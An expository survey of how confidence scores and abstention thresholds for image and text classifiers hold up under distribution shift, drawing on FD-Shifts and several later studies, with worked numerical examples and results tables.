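On ordinary test data, few methods improve on the softmax response of a single network, and ensembles do so mainly by making fewer errors. A deployed system will also receive inputs from new sources, such as scans from another hospital. These inputs can lower the classifier's accuracy, make its confidence score worse at ranking correct predictions above errors, or both, so a comparison under shift has to report accuracy as well as ranking quality.

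### Choosing the shifts

A benchmark needs several kinds of shift, because a confidence score can fail in a different way under each. The table gives examples from FD-Shifts, the benchmark that Jaeger and colleagues built to compare confidence scores for image classifiers.

| Shift | Test set | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption at graded severity | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs with noise, blur and similar damage | The score stays high after the image has lost the details that identify its class |
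| New subpopulation | BREEDS, with some kinds of animal and object withheld from training | The network recognises a class only by the kinds it has seen |
| New site | CAMELYON-17, tissue scans from a new hospital; iWildCam, wildlife photographs from new camera locations | The network relies on features of the site, such as staining or background |
| New classes near the training classes | CIFAR-100 photographs for a CIFAR-10 classifier; house-number digits withheld from training | The network confidently picks a similar class |
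| New classes far from the training classes | House numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles | The network is confident about content unrelated to its task |

Corruption is the easiest shift to produce, because a program can apply it to any labelled test set. FD-Shifts uses 15 types of corruption at five levels, which turns 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into 750,000. Testing each level separately shows the level at which a confidence score fails, although FD-Shifts reports only the average over the levels. A person should still be able to recognise the class at the strongest level. Otherwise the test contains inputs that a classifier could get right only by luck.

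New subpopulations and sites are closer to the shifts that occur in deployment, but testing on them requires extra labels, such as the breed of an animal or the hospital that made a scan. CIFAR-100 already has such labels, since its 100 classes form 20 groups of five. Jaeger and colleagues dropped one of the two vehicle groups because the two overlapped in meaning, then trained a network to recognise the remaining groups, withholding one class in each from training. A network might learn "fish" from sharks, rays, trout and flatfish, and then be tested on aquarium fish.

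Datasets used to test new classes also need a check for overlap with the training classes. FD-Shifts treats Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, as far from the CIFAR classes, although it contains cats, dogs and sports cars. If a CIFAR-10 classifier labels one of those cats "cat", the benchmark counts the correct answer as an error.

Pretraining makes it harder to know what is new to a network. The transformer in FD-Shifts was pretrained on ImageNet before being trained on each task, and BREEDS consists of ImageNet photographs. The kinds of animal withheld from task training were therefore probably not new to the network. A good result on them is weaker evidence of good performance on unfamiliar inputs than the same result from a network trained from scratch.

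### Failures and outliers as targets

Jaeger and colleagues argue that a benchmark should not reward methods for detecting shifted inputs, or outliers, if the purpose is to catch a classifier's mistakes, because a classifier gets many shifted inputs right. Their transformer correctly classified 98.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 93.2% of corrupted ones.

Suppose a classifier with those accuracies receives 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 shifted ones. A perfect outlier detector rejects every shifted image, while a perfect failure detector rejects every image the classifier gets wrong.

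| Shifted images | With a perfect outlier detector | With a perfect failure detector |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1,000 answers, 12 wrong | 1,920 answers, none wrong |
| House numbers | 1,000 answers, 12 wrong | 988 answers, none wrong |

On the corrupted images, the outlier detector rejects 932 correct predictions and accepts 12 wrong ones. It would still get a perfect score on a benchmark where the goal is to detect outliers.

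Jaeger and colleagues add that there is no exact boundary between ordinary variation and a shift. A slightly blurred photograph may count as an outlier in one benchmark and as ordinary data in another. But as long as the photograph has a true label, the classifier's prediction is either right or wrong.

The house-number row supports outlier detection. Rejecting all outliers removes every error that the new classes cause, so the two detectors differ only on the 12 ordinary errors.

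Outlier detection can have other uses, such as warning an operator that a camera lens is dirty before the classifier starts to make mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that some problems, such as spotting unusual readings in unlabelled data, have no classifier whose errors could serve as the target. They object to studies that are presented as making classification safer but test only new classes. They consider it unrealistic for most applications to assume that all failures come from new classes and none from changes that leave the labels valid.

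### How FD-Shifts compares the methods

FD-Shifts brings together scores from four research fields that had mostly used separate tests.

- Misclassification detection supplies ConfidNet.
- Selective classification supplies Deep Gamblers, with either its abstention output or its softmax response as the score.
- Uncertainty estimation supplies entropy and several scores from Monte Carlo dropout.
- Out-of-distribution detection supplies the maximum logit, the Mahalanobis distance and a method by DeVries and Taylor that trains a network with an additional confidence output.

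The softmax response is the common baseline.

Jaeger and colleagues trained classifiers on six datasets: iWildCam, BREEDS, CAMELYON-17, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 and the house-number digits of SVHN. They used a small convolutional network for SVHN, a VGG-13 for the CIFAR sets and a ResNet-50 for the other three. They also fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 transformer on every dataset. They averaged most results over five training runs, but used ten for the convolutional network on CAMELYON-17, where results varied a lot, and two on BREEDS.

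Holding the classifier fixed prevents a weak score from winning because its inventors paired it with a stronger network. However, a method that needs its own training loss keeps it, and the researchers used validation data to choose some settings separately for each score, including the transformer's learning rate and whether to train with dropout. Two scores can therefore come from networks with different accuracies.

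ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and the DeVries and Taylor method were tested only on the convolutional networks, and the Mahalanobis distance only on the transformer. The results therefore cannot show whether ConfidNet would work on a transformer or the Mahalanobis distance on a convolutional network.

### Results when the classes stay the same

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats the softmax response across a realistic range of shifts. The table gives AURC values, multiplied by 1,000, for the convolutional networks. "Dropout average" is the softmax response computed from the average of 50 dropout passes.

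| Shifted test set | Softmax response | Dropout average | ConfidNet | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new locations | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 87.8 |
| CAMELYON-17, new hospital | 143 | 151 | 132 | 143 |
| BREEDS, unseen kinds | 175 | 173 | 176 | 188 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen kinds | 230 | 217 | 232 | 233 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 290 | 312 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 94.0 |

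The conclusion treats both the first and second columns as softmax baselines, which matters for someone who can run only one pass per input. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ConfidNet beats the ordinary softmax response, 88.8 against 93.0, although the classifiers are equally accurate, and loses only to the dropout average. On CAMELYON-17, it beats both baselines on the shifted images and on the ordinary test images, where it scores 5.04 against 10.1 and 6.93.

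On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, dropout raises accuracy from 72.8% to 75.0% but hardly changes the failure AUROC, which is 86.6% compared with 86.5% for the ordinary softmax response. ConfidNet leaves accuracy at 72.8% but raises the failure AUROC to 87.8%, so it ranks errors best. The dropout average still has the best AURC because its classifier makes fewer errors. A designer could in principle combine the two methods, but FD-Shifts does not include that combination.

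ConfidNet's advantage does not carry over to iWildCam, a weakness that testing on CIFAR photographs would not have revealed. At new locations, its failure AUROC is 77.9%, compared with 90.3% for the softmax response. It is already far behind on in-distribution iWildCam images, so the shift alone doesn't explain its poor result.

Deep Gamblers training also gives uneven results. With dropout and the softmax response as its score, it has the lowest AURC on BREEDS (167) and on both shifted CIFAR-100 sets (216 and 268). At the new CAMELYON-17 hospital, its AURC is 273, almost twice that of the ordinary softmax response, and its accuracy is lower (65.2% compared with 73.9%).

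The transformer has a lower AURC than the convolutional networks on nearly all these shifts, but the softmax response again does well.

| Shifted test set | Softmax response | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new locations | 70.6 | 88.4 | 170 |
| CAMELYON-17, new hospital | 62.5 | 61.0 | 95.1 |
| BREEDS, unseen kinds | 105 | 120 | 159 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen kinds | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
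| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.77 | 10.4 | 16.0 |

The Mahalanobis distance does especially badly on unseen kinds of a known class. On CIFAR-100, its failure AUROC on these inputs is 57.6%, close to the 50% of a random score, while the softmax response reaches 81.8% at the same reported accuracy. This is expected from the argument against outlier detection, since the network can still recognise an aquarium fish as a fish even if it lies far from the training fish in feature space.

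Dropout is less dependable on the transformer. At the new hospital, the dropout average has an AURC of 304 against 62.5 for the ordinary softmax response, because its network classifies only 60.5% of the scans correctly, compared with 83.4%. The two networks were trained with different learning rates, so averaging itself may not have caused the gap. On scans from the familiar hospitals, the dropout network had the better AURC, 0.05 against 0.09, so choosing between the two systems on those scans would have selected the one that did worse at the new hospital.

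A score can also rank first under shift and still perform much worse than it did without shift. The failure AUROC of the transformer's softmax response drops from 98.1% on familiar hospitals to 78.6% on the new one, and from 94.3% to 78.2% on BREEDS. It drops only from 94.9% to 92.8% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and rises slightly at new locations on iWildCam. Testing only on corrupted images would therefore have overstated how well the score holds up under shift on this transformer.

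### Results when the classes are new

The AURC is hard to interpret in new-class tests because it depends heavily on the proportion of new-class images in the test set. FD-Shifts leaves out the classifier's errors on familiar images, so the test set contains only correct predictions and new-class images. When a convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier is tested with Tiny ImageNet as the new-class data, about 46% of the images are familiar, and the softmax response has an AURC of 198. With the larger SVHN test set, only about 25% are familiar, and the AURC rises to 429. A perfect ranking would score about 184 and 409, so most of the difference comes from the proportion of new-class images.

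The same effect can determine which method scores better. On iWildCam with some species withheld, the transformer's dropout average has a much better AURC than its softmax response (163 against 267) but a slightly worse failure AUROC (84.5% against 86.1%). Familiar images make up 61.1% of the test mix for the dropout average and 49.1% for the softmax response. A new benchmark should use the same withheld classes and the same mix for every method.

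Failure AUROC does not depend on the mix in this way, so the next table uses it, in percent. Higher is better.

| Training classes and new images | Convolutional: softmax response | Convolutional: maximum logit | Transformer: softmax response | Transformer: maximum logit | Transformer: Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, withheld species | 85.5 | 82.8 | 86.1 | 86.5 | 71.3 |
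| SVHN, withheld digits | 93.9 | 94.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images | 86.4 | 86.8 | 91.9 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 95.8 | 97.6 | 98.8 | 99.5 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 96.9 | 98.5 | 95.3 | 96.0 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 84.3 | 93.9 | 89.7 | 91.2 | 94.7 |

Under distribution shift, the maximum logit beats the softmax response in all rows for the transformer and in five of six for the convolutional networks. The largest gap, on CIFAR-100 with Tiny ImageNet, probably arises partly because the networks were chosen separately, since the two convolutional classifiers differ in accuracy. The Mahalanobis distance does best in several rows but fails badly on the withheld iWildCam species, and it does worse than the softmax response when a CIFAR-10 classifier is tested on images of house numbers.

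Jaeger and colleagues write that outlier detectors lose their advantage when the new classes are near the training classes, except on SVHN. However, their AURC rankings place the Mahalanobis distance first among the transformer's scores on three of the four near new-class tests, and last on the fourth, iWildCam. FD-Shifts gives stronger evidence that outlier detectors do badly when the classes stay the same.

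A method's success in one test may not carry over to another. With the same house-number images as the new inputs, the DeVries and Taylor method ranks first of the 12 convolutional scores when the classifier is trained on CIFAR-10, but last when the classifier is trained on CIFAR-100.

FD-Shifts also reports that disagreement between dropout passes does not work better than their average entropy on shifted images, contrary to expectation. For the convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the shifted inputs, disagreement has an AURC of 453, worse than the 429 for average entropy. On ordinary images, average entropy does tend to work better, as expected.

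### How common new classes must be

Neither the softmax response nor the Mahalanobis distance wins on both ordinary errors and new classes, so the choice depends on how often each occurs. Failure AUROC makes this easy to estimate. Suppose that, for every 1,000 familiar inputs, the classifier makes $E$ errors and the system also receives $n$ new-class inputs. All correct predictions come from the familiar inputs, so the overall failure AUROC is a weighted average:

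$$
A = \frac{E\,A_{\text{familiar}} + n\,A_{\text{new}}}{E+n}.
$$

On CIFAR-10, the transformer makes about 12 errors per 1,000 images. The softmax response ranks these errors better than the Mahalanobis distance does, by 4.5 points (94.9% against 90.4%). On Tiny ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance leads by 3.0 points. If each lead is weighted by the number of inputs that should be rejected, the Mahalanobis distance becomes the better score once there are more than $12 \times 4.5/3.0 = 18$ Tiny ImageNet images for every 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, or about 2% of all inputs.

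On CIFAR-100, the same transformer makes about 84 errors per 1,000 images, and the softmax response leads the Mahalanobis distance by 7.3 points on these errors. The Mahalanobis distance leads by 5.0 points on new-class images from Tiny ImageNet, so it matches the softmax response overall when there are about 123 of them per 1,000 familiar images, or 11% of all inputs. The more accurate a classifier is on familiar inputs, the fewer new-class images it takes for new classes to become its main source of errors.

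This estimate leaves out inputs from known classes that come from a new source. The Mahalanobis distance ranks these inputs poorly, so if they are also common, it takes even more new-class inputs to offset that weakness.

### Rounding errors in the baseline

A careless implementation could have reversed the result for the transformer. Deep learning usually uses 32-bit numbers, which have limited precision. When the largest logit exceeds all the others by about 17 or more, a 32-bit softmax rounds the largest probability to exactly 1. All such predictions then get the same score, so the score can no longer rank them.

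Jaeger and colleagues found that this rounding affected 82% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images with the transformer. It raised the AURC of the softmax response from 0.95 to 3.48 and lowered its failure AUROC from 94.9% to 85.9%. The Mahalanobis distance has an AURC of 1.48 on these images, which is worse than that of a correctly computed softmax response but much better than that of a rounded one. The convolutional network has less extreme logits, and its AURC on CIFAR-10 changed only from 5.617 to 5.620.

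They recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax, as they did for their benchmark, or dividing the logits by a temperature first. Dividing by a temperature can also change the ranking for reasons unrelated to numerical precision, so 64-bit conversion gives the cleaner baseline. A study that reports a large gain over the softmax response of an accurate transformer should state the numerical precision it used.

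### Images of random pixels

FD-Shifts compares rankings, but an operator has to set a threshold before the shift happens. Pugnana and colleagues tested this on the 20 image datasets in their benchmark. They kept the thresholds for the seven target coverages and gave the systems images of random pixels. These images have no correct class, so the ideal coverage is zero.

None of the 16 methods rejected all the random images on every dataset. The two best methods used the same ensemble of networks with different scores.

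| Score | Noise accepted at 99% target coverage | At 70% target coverage | Average over all targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based score, meant to detect disagreement | 46.2% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| Averaged softmax response | 70.1% | 21.7% | 35.3% |

This reverses their order on ordinary data. One possible reason is that each network in the ensemble is confident about the noise but picks a different class. The mean of their largest probabilities would then be high, but so would the entropy of the combined output, and high entropy leads the system to abstain.

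The share of meaningless answers depends on how common noise images are. Suppose a fault turns 10% of a system's images into noise. With the averaged softmax response and a threshold for 99% coverage, the system would answer about 89 ordinary images and 7 noise images out of every 100, so 7% of its answers would be meaningless. A threshold for 70% coverage would reduce that share to 3%, but the system would reject many more ordinary images.

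The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. On SVHN, most methods accepted almost no noise at the five lowest target coverages. On TissueMNIST, a set of microscope images of kidney cells, most accepted nearly all of it at every target. Only the entropy-based ensemble score and the error predictor REG rejected all of it. REG was among the worst methods on ordinary errors, which is another case of a score performing very differently on the two tasks.

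Random pixels are an extreme test, and a simple check of image statistics could catch them before they reach the classifier. A method that fails this test cannot be trusted to notice unfamiliar inputs, but passing is weak evidence that it would notice images from a new hospital or of an unseen animal. Pugnana and colleagues also tested less extreme shifts. They conclude that existing methods do not reject consistently under shift, and that practitioners should consider this before using them in changing conditions.

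### Satellite images at increasing severity

Recent systems often reuse one large pretrained network for many tasks. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether abstention still works for such networks when satellite and aerial images deteriorate. They compared 16 encoders, which turn an image into a list of features. Eight are geospatial foundation models, pretrained on satellite or aerial images. Seven were trained on everyday photographs, and one uses random, untrained filters. They kept every encoder fixed and trained only a single layer on top of each to classify images from four datasets.

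They then added artificial clouds with shadows, sensor noise or motion blur, each at five levels of severity, and measured the excess AURC and the gain in accuracy from abstaining on the 10% of images with the lowest confidence. As severity rose, the average gain fell to about zero. It fell slightly below zero for the random encoder under cloud and for three geospatial models (OLMo-Base, TerraMind and DOFA-Base) under sensor noise.

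The gain can fall towards zero for two reasons. The confidence scores may have become useless, since rejecting images at random gives an expected gain of zero, or accuracy may have fallen, which lowers the largest possible gain. If accuracy is $a$ and the system rejects 10% of images, all of them wrongly classified, accuracy on the remaining 90% is $a/0.9$, so the gain cannot exceed $a/9$. The table compares this limit with the ranking quality at several levels. Its last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from averages over all encoders and datasets.

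| Condition | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Largest possible gain | Normalised AURC (0 perfect, 1 random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84% | 0.038 | 9.3 points | 0.26 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 0.187 | 3.8 points | 0.51 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 0.201 | 1.7 points | 0.71 |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 47% | 0.148 | 5.2 points | 0.42 |

At the highest cloud level, even a perfect confidence score could gain less than two percentage points of accuracy by rejecting 10% of the images, so the fall in the gain overstates how much the ranking worsens. The ranking still gets much worse, moving from about a quarter to almost three quarters of the way from perfect to random.

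Lehmann and colleagues point out a similar distortion in the excess AURC. Under sensor noise, it improves again beyond level 2, but only because accuracy is approaching chance, where even a good ranking can do little to lower the AURC. Normalising the AURC, or reporting the largest possible gain alongside the observed one, would make such results easier to interpret.

Rejecting 10% of the images is also a poor response when two thirds of the answers are wrong. When cloud is heavy, an operator would need to reject far more, and might prefer to reject every image. At level 5, cloud covers the whole image, so the ground may sometimes be too obscured to classify.

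The main danger is that models make these errors with high confidence. Lehmann and colleagues counted the images whose features moved more than the median and which the classifier got wrong with a confidence above 0.9. These made up about 14% of test images for the geospatial models and 6% for the encoders trained on everyday photographs, although the two groups of models were about equally accurate on clean images. A confidence threshold would accept most of these errors.

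They suggest that the geospatial models' features change too little when images are damaged. On a scale where 1 means that the features of clean and damaged images have the same overall arrangement, these models averaged 0.82 and the others 0.61. If the features hardly change, the layer on top is unlikely to lower its confidence. Panopticon, a geospatial model built to work with any sensor, doesn't fit this explanation. It scored 0.79 but had the smallest share of confident errors, about 3%.

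The groups also differ in architecture, size and training method, so the comparison cannot establish that pretraining on satellite images causes the overconfidence. It also does not show what would happen if the whole encoder were fine-tuned. Two common remedies did not solve the problem when the encoder was fixed. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images barely changed the geospatial models' calibration error in moderate cloud, which was 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without it. Ensembles of five top layers only partly reduced the error. Lehmann and colleagues judged these remedies by calibration, so the remedies' effect on the ranking of errors is still unknown.

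## Setting thresholds and choosing scores for shifted inputs

Researchers compute the risk–coverage curves behind FD-Shifts and similar benchmarks from the shifted inputs, so the curves don't show how a threshold set before the shift performs after it. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) defines the curve this way, with coverage and risk at each threshold both measured on the test data. A coverage of 80% therefore usually corresponds to a different threshold on the shifted curve than on the ordinary one.

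### A threshold set for 80% coverage and 2% error

Suppose a hospital wants a classifier to classify 80% of its scans with a 2% error rate. The hospital scores 1,000 of its own labelled scans and sets the threshold at 0.90. A second hospital then installs the same system.

| Confidence score | Familiar scans | Errors | New-hospital scans | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or higher | 500 | 4 | 300 | 12 |
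| 0.90 to 0.95 | 300 | 12 | 250 | 32 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 120 | 24 | 250 | 75 |
| Below 0.70 | 80 | 40 | 200 | 100 |

On the familiar scans, the system gives 800 answers, 16 of them wrong, so it meets both targets. At the new hospital, it gives 550 answers, 44 of them wrong, so coverage drops to 55% and selective risk rises to 8%. The new hospital's risk–coverage curve includes a point at 80% coverage and 14.9% risk, but the system reaches it only if the threshold is lowered to 0.70. The curve doesn't show where the old threshold of 0.90 falls.

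Coverage drops because fewer scans score 0.90 or more. The risk rises mainly because scans with the same score are now wrong more often. The error rate rises from 0.8% to 4% among scans scoring at least 0.95, and from 4% to 12.8% among those scoring between 0.90 and 0.95. If both rates had stayed the same, the new mix of scores would have produced a risk of only 2.3%. Error rates at a given score can rise even under pure covariate shift, where every scan would get the same true label at either hospital, because each band now contains different scans.

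The new hospital can restore 80% coverage without labels by choosing the threshold that 80% of its own scans reach, but that would almost double the error rate. To meet the error target again, it needs labelled scans, and even those would not be enough here because the strictest threshold in the table still gives a 4% error rate.

### Which guarantees lapse

Selection with Guaranteed Risk limits the selective risk only for inputs from the same source as the calibration examples. The same is true of the binomial bound in *SIFT* (2026), a study of how to verify the written reasoning of language models. In the hospital example, 16 errors in 800 answers give an upper bound of about 3% on the error probability at 95% confidence. This bound holds for the first hospital, but scans from the second have a different error probability, and the calibration data put no limit on it.

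Conformal methods, which give guarantees without assuming a particular data distribution, have the same weakness. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) presents a basic method that requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration and test examples are equally likely to occur in any order. Scans from two different hospitals violate this. The method can control either the share of all inputs that are accepted and wrong or the error rate among accepted inputs. In the example, the first rises from 1.6% to 4.4% and the second from 2% to 8%. The first rises less because the system answers fewer scans after the shift.

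The coverage guarantee also lapses under shift, so a violation can be used to detect the shift. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) does this with a bound on coverage that holds with high probability for in-distribution inputs. With 1,000 inputs and a true coverage of 80%, observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so a drop to 55% would be far too large to attribute to chance. The check needs no labels, but it would miss a shift that left 800 scans above the threshold and made 80 of those answers wrong.

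*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends a statistical test that compares the network's features on old and new inputs, which might catch such a case. It also suggests adapting the network, for example by fine-tuning it on inputs from the new source. Fine-tuning changes the confidence scores, so the operator would then have to set the threshold again.

### Testing a frozen threshold

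A benchmark can measure what happens to a threshold under shift with a few additions to the usual procedure.

1. Choose the score and tune its settings on in-distribution validation data.
2. On separate in-distribution calibration data, set one threshold for a target coverage and another for a target error rate.
3. Freeze the classifier, the score, its settings and both thresholds.
4. Apply them to fresh in-distribution test data, to see how far the system misses its targets without any shift.
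5. Apply them to each shift and each severity separately. Report the coverage, the selective risk, the number of accepted inputs and the accuracy at full coverage.
6. Report failure AUROC or normalised AURC for each test set as well.

Averaging over severities would hide the differences between them. If coverage is 78% under light blur and 12% under heavy blur, the average of 45% describes neither. When a target is missed, an operator can use the ranking metric in the last step to judge whether a new threshold may help. It may if the ranking is still good, but no threshold will help if the ranking is nearly random.

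Pugnana and colleagues carried out part of this test. Besides giving their systems random pixels, they froze the thresholds and tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on CIFAR-100 photographs, handwritten-digit classifiers on pictures of clothing, and house-number classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs. They treated all these images as new-class inputs.

With thresholds set for 99% coverage, no method rejected every image. At 70%, the ensemble with averaged softmax response accepted about 5.7% of the CIFAR-100 photographs, and every other method accepted more than 8%. SelectiveNet accepted none of the photographs given to the house-number classifier at target coverages of 70% and 75%. On random pixels, the ensemble did better with the entropy-based score, averaged over 20 datasets, so the best score depends on what the unfamiliar images look like. Pugnana and colleagues explain that all their methods are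 built to reject ambiguous inputs. These methods reject an unfamiliar image if it falls near a decision boundary.

Because every answer to a new-class input is wrong, these tests don't show how the selective risk at a frozen threshold changes under covariate shift.

### Generalised selective classification and logit margins

In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun propose evaluating a score on all the inputs a deployed system might receive. Their generalised selective classification pools in-distribution, covariate-shifted and new-class inputs and measures coverage and selective risk over the whole pool.

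To show how this differs from outlier detection, they tested EVA, an accurate ImageNet classifier, on a mixture of ordinary ImageNet photographs and images from new classes. ViM, a feature-based outlier detector, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.765 for the logit margin. But selective risk fell as the logit margin rejected more images and rose as ViM did, because ViM also rejected many correct predictions.

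Liang and colleagues prefer the logit margin, the winning logit minus the runner-up, partly because the scale of the logits does not affect how it ranks inputs. They also use an example with four classes of points in a plane to argue that it rejects the right inputs. The classes are centred at (±0.71, ±0.71), with a variance of 0.15 in each direction, and each class's logit is the dot product of the point and the class centre. The values below follow from this set-up.

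| Point | Softmax response | Logit margin | True chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.40 | 0 | 50% |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.37 | 0.42 | 89% |

The first point lies on the boundary between two classes. The second lies inside one class but near the centre of the plane, where the softmax function still gives all four classes a sizeable probability. The logit margin ranks the two points correctly, but softmax response reverses them.

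Liang and colleagues expect the margin to help under moderate shift, because a point that crosses a boundary after a small displacement is still close to it and so has a low margin. When they moved every point at random by up to 0.5 in each direction, the margin still gave the best curve. With displacements of up to 2, the classes were so mixed that the margin was no longer the best score at high coverage.

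The fault in the same example lies in the softmax temperature, so a simpler remedy is for the operator to tune it. Dividing the logits by 0.15 makes the softmax outputs equal to the true class probabilities, and softmax response then gives the optimal ranking.

Liang and colleagues also test a geometric margin. They divide each logit by the length of that class's weight vector in the network's last layer, which gives the signed distance from the input's features to the class's hyperplane. The score is the gap between the two largest distances. The class with the largest distance may not be the one the network predicts. For example, if two classes have logits of 6 and 4 and weight lengths of 3 and 1, the network predicts the first class, but the distances are 2 and 4, so the score measures the second class's lead. In most of the experiments, the two margins performed about equally well.

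The next table compares the logit margin with softmax response. Each figure is an average selective risk in percent, first over all coverages (the AURC) and then over coverages up to 10%. The four ImageNet classifiers were tested on a mix of ordinary, corrupted and new-class photographs. The iWildCam test mixes familiar and new camera locations, and the Amazon test mixes product reviews from two groups of reviewers.

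| Test | Softmax response, all coverages | Logit margin, all coverages | Softmax response, up to 10% | Logit margin, up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, EVA | 6.56 | 5.43 | 5.21 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ConvNext | 9.26 | 8.88 | 4.04 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNext | 11.0 | 10.2 | 5.36 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, VOLO | 10.5 | 10.6 | 1.86 | 0.68 |
| iWildCam | 10.1 | 10.0 | 1.38 | 1.84 |
| Amazon reviews | 14.0 | 14.2 | 1.88 | 1.83 |

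On ImageNet, the logit margin greatly reduces errors among the most trusted predictions, which matters to someone who answers only the safest tenth of inputs. Over the whole curve, the gain is modest for three classifiers and absent for the fourth. There is no consistent gain on the other two tasks.

The ImageNet mixture is also a weak test for new classes. It contains 950,000 corrupted images, 50,000 ordinary ones and 17,256 from new classes, so about 93% of its images are corrupted. When the test set contained only ordinary and new-class images, softmax response had the better AURC on ConvNext (11.4 against 11.8) and VOLO (12.7 against 13.3).

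All these figures use thresholds recomputed on the test data, and Liang and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to future work. Scaling all the logits by the same positive factor doesn't change how the margin ranks predictions, but it can change which ones pass a fixed threshold. If sensor noise shrank every logit by a fifth, a threshold of 5 would accept only inputs whose margin had been at least 6.25 before.

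### Scores from a likelihood ratio

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result about the best way to decide which of two hypotheses produced an observation. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier's prediction is correct and that it is wrong. Let $p_c(x)$ be the probability density of inputs the classifier gets right, and $p_w(x)$ the density of those it gets wrong. According to the lemma, among all rules that reject the same share of correct predictions, the one that accepts the fewest errors puts a threshold on the ratio $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$.

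Bayes' rule connects this ratio to the chance $q(x)$ that the prediction is right. If $\pi$ is the classifier's overall accuracy, then

$$
\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}.
$$

Suppose the accuracy is 90%, and one kind of input makes up 2% of the correct predictions and 10% of the errors. The ratio is 0.2, so the odds of being right are 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, or a 64% chance. Since $q$ always rises with the ratio, the optimal ranking is the same as that of Chow's rule with true probabilities. The lemma is useful in practice because it suggests another way to estimate this ranking, from the network's features.

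Heng and Soh first use it to explain the existing scores. Under the condition that makes softmax response optimal, the logit margin is also approximately optimal, provided the classes below the top two have a negligible share of the probability.

Their own scores compare an input with the training examples the classifier got right and those it got wrong. The first, Δ-MDS, computes a separate set of class averages and a separate covariance matrix for each group. If $D_c(x,j)$ and $D_w(x,j)$ are the Mahalanobis distances from the input's features to the averages for class $j$ in the correct and the wrong group, the score is

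$$
s_{\Delta\text{-MDS}}(x) = \min_j D_w(x,j)^2 - \min_j D_c(x,j)^2.
$$

It is high when the input lies near correctly classified examples and far from misclassified ones. The proof that it is optimal assumes normally distributed features. The second score, Δ-KNN, drops that assumption and uses the nearest individual examples:

$$
s_{\Delta\text{-KNN}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln v_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln u_i,
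$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the distances to the $i$-th nearest correct and wrong example. Heng and Soh recommend a $k$ between 25 and 50. They prove that the version with only the $k$-th distances becomes optimal as the number of examples grows. In practice they add a multiple of the logit margin to either score.

Heng and Soh note that $p_c$ and $p_w$ can describe any mixture of familiar and shifted inputs, so their theory needs no separate treatment of shift. But the scores estimate these densities from in-distribution training examples and, unlike calibrators trained on mixed text domains, do not use errors from a second source. The proofs therefore do not guarantee an optimal ranking after a shift.

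The table gives normalised AURC, where lower is better. The image columns average results over four test sets: ImageNet alone, and ImageNet mixed with a newly collected version, with sketches, or with the most heavily corrupted images. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, classifies an image by comparing it with a short description of each class. The Amazon column uses reviews from the shifted test set.

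| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.479 | 0.264 | 0.226 | 0.401 |
| Logit margin | 0.239 | 0.172 | 0.207 | 0.410 |
| Δ-MDS | 0.263 | 0.180 | 0.380 | 0.422 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.235 | 0.188 | 0.521 | 0.412 |
| Δ-MDS plus logit margin | 0.193 | 0.157 | 0.195 | 0.401 |
| Δ-KNN plus logit margin | 0.187 | 0.166 | 0.202 | 0.394 |

On CLIP, the Δ scores more than halve the normalised AURC of the distance scores they modify. But on their own they seldom beat the logit margin, and on ResNet-50 they are far worse than softmax response. The combinations do better on all three image classifiers, although for ResNet-50 they beat the logit margin by at most about 0.01. Softmax response is still the best score for ResNet-50 on the mixture with sketches, at 0.196 against 0.215 for the better combination. For the reviews, adding softmax response to Δ-MDS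 works best, at 0.387.

When the inputs included new classes, Δ-MDS alone improved EVA's selective prediction. Averaged over four datasets, the AURC was 0.057 with Δ-MDS, compared with 0.066 for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, 0.068 for the logit margin and 0.082 for softmax response.

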